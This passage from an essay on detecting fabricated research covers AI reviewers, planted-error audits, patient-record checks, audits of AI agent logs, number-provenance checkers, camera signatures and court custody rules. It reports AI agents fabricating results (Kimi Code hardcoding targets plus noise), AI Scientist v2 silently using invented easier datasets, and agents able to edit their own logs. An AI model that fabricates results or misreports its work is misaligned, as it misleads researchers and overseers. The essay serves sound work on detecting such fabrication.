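The mismatch rates also count papers in which a setting described in the text differed from the one in the code, which can be a slip rather than an invented result. At the other extreme, one of Kimi Code's papers reported results that no model had produced. The agent had written target figures into the code, which generated "measurements" by adding random variation to them. Nobody inspected the files behind the ICLR papers, so the experiment cannot show how often human authors' results would have failed the same check.

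Seeing a paper's files changed some scores far more than others, which the averages hide. A Kimi Code paper on privacy scored 5.30 from its manuscript, about the same as a typical rejected human paper, but 0 from all three reviewers who saw its files. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to have used 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. It scored 5.60 from the manuscript, level with the average accepted ICLR paper, and 5.33 when reviewers could see the files. Reviewers with access to the files may therefore still miss a discrepancy, or find it and not lower the score because of it.

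*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment without any files, found a similar failure to act on doubts. Its panel of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 often accepted fabricated papers, and reviewers that raised integrity concerns often still gave those papers scores high enough for acceptance.

### Planting 357 errors in real papers

ResearchArena measured scores, but an editor may care more about whether an AI reviewer can find a specific fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 15 astrophysics preprints from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from July 2026. All 30 were newer than the training data of every model involved, so no model could have been trained on the originals.

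They made three altered copies of each paper, with up to four errors per copy, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. The 357 errors were of four types. A citation error might reverse a cited study's conclusion, a numerical error might make percentages add up to more than 100, and a mathematical error might change a sign in an equation. The "general" errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. A panel of three AI models then judged whether each review had identified the planted errors.

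The researchers tested twelve reviewer systems. Some were single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost a thousand lines of detailed instructions. Others could run code or look up papers. The table shows results for ten of the systems and breaks down the astrophysics results by error type.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
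|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short request | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
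| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 40.7% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Given the same short request, GPT-5.5 found about 49 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in astrophysics, and 53 points more in machine learning. With gaps this large, it makes little sense to rate "AI reviewers" as a group. Readers learn almost nothing from a journal's statement that it checked a paper with AI unless the journal also names the model and the instructions. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained specifically on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost none of the errors even in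 machine learning, the field it was trained on, presumably because it had learned the style of reviews and not how to find errors.

Results depended on the instructions as well as the model. Claude Code, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can run programs, found only 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short request. That was fewer than the same model found without tools, probably because Claude Code had only read the paper and replied. With the long instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and found 61.0%.

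Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics because a reviewer often needs the cited paper to see that an author has misdescribed it. Claude Code could have downloaded those papers but never did. Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, has to retrieve them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors, compared with at most 26.7% for any other system. Its advantage disappeared in machine learning, where GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code all found 58% to 60% of the citation errors when given the long instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest this is because the models already knew more of that literature.

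Skepthical's overall lead also deserves some caution because its makers ran the test. They froze the system the day before the astrophysics preprints appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. But Skepthical uses models from three companies and makes many more model calls than a single reviewer. GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of it in both fields when given a shorter version of the detailed instructions.

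### False alarms and the limits of planted errors

On the clean copies, most systems raised few objections that were clearly wrong. For each of the nine systems other than the two small specialist models, fewer than 9% of objections in astrophysics were clearly false. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of those nine and reached 22.7% for the worst. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

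These rates count flags rather than papers, so they do not measure specificity. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Most of the rest concerned the authors' own mistakes or debatable points. A reviewer like this can be very useful to an author who wants to fix mistakes, but an editor who treated any flag as a sign of fabrication would probably suspect almost every honest paper.

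The detection rates do not measure sensitivity to fabrication, because each planted error contradicted another passage, a rule of arithmetic or a cited source, and a paper with wholly invented results may contradict nothing. The test was also fairly small, and people checked the AI panel's detection decisions for only one paper. Still, planting errors gives each case a known right answer, which conference decisions do not.

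### Will better models and tools solve this?

Defenders of AI review can reasonably reply that these experiments tested systems that are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and reviewed papers for ResearchArena, and several newer models have appeared since. Some old weaknesses have nearly disappeared. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts beyond what chance would explain, while none of the five newer language models changed more than 6%. Better instructions and tools also helped in the planted-error test, and a current model would probably find more of the errors than GPT-5.5 did.

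That is a good argument for using a strong AI reviewer to look for contradictions. A human volunteer is unlikely to recalculate every figure in a paper, and software can do it in minutes. Tools that retrieve cited papers also bring in evidence the author did not write. A journal could also respond more strongly to serious doubts, for example by requiring a senior editor to approve any paper an AI reviewer flags for possible fabrication, whatever the paper's score.

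However, fakers can also use better AI reviewers. Skepthical and the Stanford tool are open to the public, so a faker can submit a draft, correct the contradictions the tool finds and submit it again. An honest author would do the same, and both manuscripts would improve. A fabrication that survives a more thorough AI review of the text is therefore likely to be more consistent.

A more capable model also cannot recover information that the manuscript leaves out. The compiler paper's claim of 87 benchmarks looked plausible, and Zhang and colleagues had to examine the code and output to discover that 67 of the programs were missing. A better reader might have suspected the claim, but would still have needed those files to check it.

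## Checking the record of how evidence was made

An editor who asks for the files behind a paper wants to know what produced a result and whether the authors can show that, rather than whether the result looks real. Files of this kind exposed the missing benchmarks in the ResearchArena experiment.

### Patient records at one journal

John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia* whose test for trial groups that are too alike appears in an earlier section, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He counted data as false if he found, for example, copied rows, impossible values, wrong calculations or tables taken from other papers. He called a trial a "zombie" if its problems were bad enough that he would have expected a retraction.

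| Group of trials | Number | False data found | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Submitted before the March 2019 policy change | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| Submitted after it | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the value of the records, because Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. At first he asked for records only if something already looked wrong, such as an author's history or an implausible result. From 2019, the journal routinely asked for records from authors in seven countries, including China, India and Egypt.

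The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they cover every trial, whether or not Carlisle had its records. The share of trials with records rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which he found false data rose about sevenfold. The submissions may have got worse over the same period, but probably not by that much.

Carlisle found false data only slightly more often when specific concerns had led him to request a trial's records. He found it in 8 of those 16 trials (50%), compared with 59 of the 137 trials (43%) with records after the policy changed.

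A faker has to get far more numbers right in a spreadsheet than in a published paper. A typical paper in the study reported averages and standard deviations for about five characteristics of the patients before treatment, or about ten numbers, while the median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured cells by value in Excel to make repeats stand out, and sorted the rows in different ways. He had to sort one trial's spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, by age, height and weight before he saw that someone had copied whole segments. His own test of summary statistics would have missed most of the false data, since 84% of the affected trials had unremarkable baseline averages.

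Even with the records, he missed some fakes. He did not notice repeated sequences of numbers in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

The study's main weakness is that it records one man's opinion. Carlisle knew who had written each trial and where, and he was more willing to condemn work by authors who had already submitted a zombie. Not everything he called false was fabricated. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what it considered honest mistakes. The study also predates the GPT-4o datasets that passed every check in Taloni and colleagues' test, so a convincing spreadsheet is probably easier to fake now.

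Journals have the most power to obtain a trial's records before they publish it. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that problematic trials at *Anaesthesia* tended to have fewer authors and each came from a single centre, but were otherwise hard to distinguish from other trials. Identifying them often depended on patient records, which are frequently unavailable after publication.

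Authors are often willing to share their records when a journal asks. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a journal that, for nine months, requested records for every trial it sent to peer review. Of 68 research teams, 59 supplied them, although most of the manuscripts had made no statement about sharing data. Six teams reported mistakes in their own papers after receiving the request, before the journal had pointed any out. Bramley did not count false data or check whether the records reproduced the results, so the high response rate does not show that the trials were sound.

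### Reading an AI agent's logs

Research by AI agents should be easier to audit than a clinical trial, because the software can log every command it runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much those logs help, using two systems that run experiments and write papers automatically, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

In one experiment, researchers gave the systems a classification task in which they had deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. A system that learned the correct rule should have scored about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, which might have impressed a reader who did not know about the wrong labels. Its logs showed that it had often used a small part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

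Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half with the flaw and half without. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an auditor to identify the flawed projects, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code added.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
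| Reporting a misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Running many versions and reporting the best | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper. This makes sense for the last flaw in particular, because the versions an agent leaves out of its paper appear only in the logs.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low to justify accusing anyone. With the logs, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of its flags would be right, compared with 11% when it saw only the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model and was small for its time.

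A newer auditor did much better on a different task. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a report by their own research system and altered 25 to make the results look better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then had to find the altered claims. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.965 with access to the system's full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record GPT-5.6-Sol must have missed most of the altered claims.

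How a system organises its record also matters. When Queen and colleagues repeated the test with two other research systems, whose logs were less orderly, the auditors found fewer of the altered claims. In one report, the researchers had raised the stated share of the data that included a certain measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted merely pointed to another file that held the true value.

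They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four could also question an AI agent with access to the full record, and found an average of 3.5 each. With four people in each group, this is only a rough indication, and the researchers were testing their own product. But the gap fits the results from the automated auditors. It also suggests that releasing code is not enough if readers don't have time to read it.

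Most AI research systems do not yet provide such a record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found released code for 83% of them, but only 38% had released the execution logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication* why searching the files for each number in the paper fails as a check. They used papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems. An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 submissions met its standard for integrity.

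The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results, which left 211. Of these, 158 came from the result that the paper described. Another 47 were in the agent's files, but only as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining six were not in the files. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

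A check that tested only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. In a quantum computing paper, for example, it accepted a multiplier of 1.57 because the files recorded that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret the pattern as careless reporting rather than invention. Several of their examples support this, such as a standard deviation reported as an error rate and an old method's score credited to a new one. But when they changed the last digits of real numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. A plausible number invented by an agent would therefore usually seem to have been borrowed from another result, so the four-in-five figure cannot rule out a good deal of invention.

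Their checker looks for the source of each number in a paper. It first extracts numbers with at least two significant digits, along with the surrounding words or, in a table, the row and column labels. It then searches the files that the experiments produced. It ignores the paper, the code and any notes, because a number typed by an agent is not evidence that an experiment produced it. An entry in the experiment files matches if it rounds to the number printed in the paper.

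The checker scores each match by how many words its label shares with the claim:

score = shared words ÷ (√(all different words in the two) × √(words in the claim))

Suppose a claim has nine words, a file entry has ten, and they share three. There are 16 different words altogether, so the score is 3 ÷ (4 × 3), or 0.25. The checker requires at least 0.12.

The checker also repeats the search with ten decoys, each of which is the same claim with a slightly different number. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any decoy scores as well as the claimed number, the match could easily be a coincidence, so the checker does not certify the claim.

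One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The people who traced the numbers by hand agreed with both decisions.

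Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) came from the right result. However, it certifies only about 23% of all results, an estimate that corrects for the extra certified claims the researchers deliberately included in their sample.

A reader should not treat the other 77% as false, because people traced 80 of the 126 uncertified claims in the sample to the right source. Some of these came from sentences with several numbers, where the extra words lowered the score. Others came from files with vague labels, or from grids of similar results in which a decoy matched just as well. The checker is useful for clearing numbers so a person can spend time on the rest.

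A language model was better than the checker at recognizing properly sourced numbers but worse at rejecting unsupported ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers, compared with 49% for the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. On claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were correct.

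### Recalculating each number as an agent types it

A number is much easier to trace if its author says where it came from. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) requires an AI writing agent to attach a short program, called a recipe, to every number it adds to a paper. The recipe must calculate the number from raw data that existed before the writing session, and it may not simply contain the answer. Each time the agent edits the paper, other software runs the recipes and reports any number that does not match. For example, if the agent writes an accuracy of 84.8% but the data give 81.8421%, the software reports the error to the agent immediately.

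The method was tested on a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added to papers while revising them. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 were wrong. Recalculation caught 12 of the 13, while a search for matching stored values caught one. Each method wrongly flagged about one in eight correct numbers. The search did badly because many of the agents' numbers were new calculations that had never been stored.

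In a second test, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise them. With no check, about three errors per paper remained, and adding an optional check barely changed this. When the check ran automatically after each edit, no errors remained, even under instructions not to weaken the paper's headline results. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 removed every error even when the check was optional, so the benefit of making it automatic depends on the model.

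The check can miss two kinds of problem. First, a recipe can correctly calculate the wrong thing, as when one counted 14 data series where the text meant 12 distinct ones. Second, the check takes the raw data as given, so PaperAnchor would pass a paper whose numbers all follow from measurements that nobody made. The same limit applies to the checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, and to the tests in which researchers altered claims but left the underlying record genuine. All of them compare a paper with its files, so somebody still has to verify that the files reflect what actually happened.

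### What a camera's signature proves

One way to make that connection is to have the instrument sign its own files. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and several camera makers.

A camera that follows the standard holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel of the image changes. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, signs the record with its private key, and stores the signed record in the image file.

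Anyone who receives the file can check it with free software. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key made the signature, and checks that a recognised organisation has vouched for the public key. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record of the change and keeps the earlier one, so a reader can see the history of edits.

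| What happened | Result of the check | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file after the camera signed it | Valid signature | The file is what the holder of the key signed |
| Someone altered the picture without signing it again | Invalid signature | The file changed after signing |
| A website or a screenshot removed the record | No signature | Very little |
| The camera photographed a fake picture on a screen | Valid signature | The camera took this photograph, but the scene in it may be false |

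The third case, a missing signature, is very common. Suppose that 2% of images are fake, that 5% of genuine ones carry a signature and that no fakes do. A missing signature would then raise the probability that an image was fake from 2% to only 2.1%. Some image generators label their output as AI-made, but a missing label is similarly weak evidence that an image is genuine, since a faker can remove the label by taking a screenshot. Under the standard, an invisible watermark can help software find the lost record in an online database, but only if someone added the watermark and stored the record there.

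The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix. If someone photographs a fabricated image on a high-quality screen, the recorded time, camera model and hash may all be correct. Some cameras also record depth, which can reveal that a supposed street scene was flat. But depth would not help detect a fabricated western blot, since real blots are also flat, or catch a researcher who photographs a real blot from the wrong experiment.

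The signing system can also have faults. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Z6III camera to get a valid signature on a picture from another source. Revoking the certificates was the right response, but honest photographers also lost the benefit of their existing signatures.

Signatures on scientific images would be most useful if the microscope or blot scanner added them and the laboratory kept the original files. A journal could then compare a published figure with a file that the authors could not have edited undetected. The journal would still need to verify which sample was imaged.

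### Chain of custody in court

Courts have a much older way of connecting an object to an event, called a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has held the object from its collection until the trial. A police officer who takes a blood sample seals and labels it, then signs and dates a form. Each person who later opens or moves the sample does the same. If the laboratory result seems wrong, a lawyer can question each of them about what they did.

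Investigators usually record a hash of a digital file when they collect it and then work on a copy. If the copy's hash matches the recorded one at trial, the copy is the same as the file they collected. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person to certify such a match in writing instead of testifying.

Custody records cannot show whether evidence was fabricated before it entered custody. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Even a perfect chain of custody from the day the informant handed over the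 material would have shown only that it had not been altered since.

Brinsa points out that nobody has established that AI made the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it. Federal rulemakers learned about the case because a judge mentioned it in a survey. There may be other cases that nobody mentioned.

The existing test, Rule 901(a), is easy to pass. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a recording, a witness who recognises the voice can be enough. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) gives the abstract of a law review article that criticises this arrangement, arguing that the rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the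 process to work, or at least know when they cannot. The experiments on photographs and scientific images in earlier sections give good reason to doubt that assumption.

The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) to address this problem. Under the version it considered in 2025, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support that finding. If the party does so, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the ordinary one. The judge applies this standard before the jury sees the item.

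The first step is meant to stop lawyers from challenging every inconvenient recording, which would bring the liar's dividend into court. But it could disadvantage the victim of a good fake. A defendant who knows that a conversation never took place may have no access to the phone that supposedly recorded it, and no other way to show signs of fabrication. A judge could help by ordering the other side to hand over the original file and device early in the case.

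The draft is not in force, so for now judges have to work with the general rule. Brinsa still called it a working draft in October 2026. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported that judges were considering changes to the rules and that OpenAI and Meta had warned about deepfakes, but that courts had seen few cases. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disputes about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI, and reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

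### What it costs to demand records

Medical records are private, and removing names does not always make patients anonymous. A hospital may be able to give an editor a spreadsheet in confidence but not publish it. One of the teams that Bramley contacted refused on ethical grounds. Camera records can also endanger honest people. A journalist who photographs police violence may not want the file to reveal where she was standing or which camera she owns. The C2PA standard lets people leave out such details, though each omission leaves readers less to check.

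A laboratory can protect some of this information by depositing a hash instead of the data. On the day of an experiment, the laboratory calculates a hash of its raw file and sends the hash to an outside register that records the date. The hash of a large spreadsheet reveals almost nothing about the patients in it. If a dispute arises years later, an investigator can examine the file in private and confirm that it has not changed.

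Checking records also takes time and storage. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to run their checker on all 135 submissions in the benchmark, but 15 had result files too large to check within the time limit, and another 16 exceeded the 10 gigabytes of storage available. A microscope can produce that much data in a day. An audit that skips large projects because they need too much time or storage may overlook some of the most influential results.

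A strict rule requiring records of how evidence was made could exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A retired scientist may have thrown out old notebooks, and a clinic may keep its records on paper. A witness to a crime may have only a compressed copy of a video, sent by a friend. In the subtitle to his essay, Brinsa warns that if a file alone cannot show that it is authentic, "whoever holds its history wins". That would favour companies and governments with good archives over individuals.

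Refusing to share records is weak evidence of fraud if few papers are fabricated. At *Anaesthesia*, 9 of the 68 teams (about 13%) supplied no patient records. Suppose that 2% of papers are fabricated, that everyone who fabricates a paper refuses to share records, and that 13% of honest authors also refuse. Only about 14% of the refusals would then come from fabricators. An editor can reasonably decline to publish a trial that nobody can check, but should not tell the authors' university, on the basis of a refusal alone, that they have probably committed fraud.

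Fakers can also forge records. Luo and colleagues altered some of the AI systems' logs to match flaws they had planted in the code. A dishonest researcher could edit a log to hide a flaw just as easily. Language models can already write plausible laboratory notes, and an agent that controls its own log could change it without anyone's help.

Forgery becomes much harder when someone else holds part of the record. A researcher can rewrite a spreadsheet, but not the hospital's appointment system, the supplier's invoices for mice or a hash of the data that an outside register received two years earlier. Registering a hash means that a forger has to commit to every number before seeing the reviewers' questions, though it does not prove that the data are true, since the forger could have invented them beforehand.

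Editors do not need to check all of this for every paper. They could choose a few trials at random and ask each hospital's records office to confirm ten appointment dates from the trial's spreadsheet. A team that had invented its patients could pass only if someone in the records office lied for it, and the check would take an honest team an afternoon.
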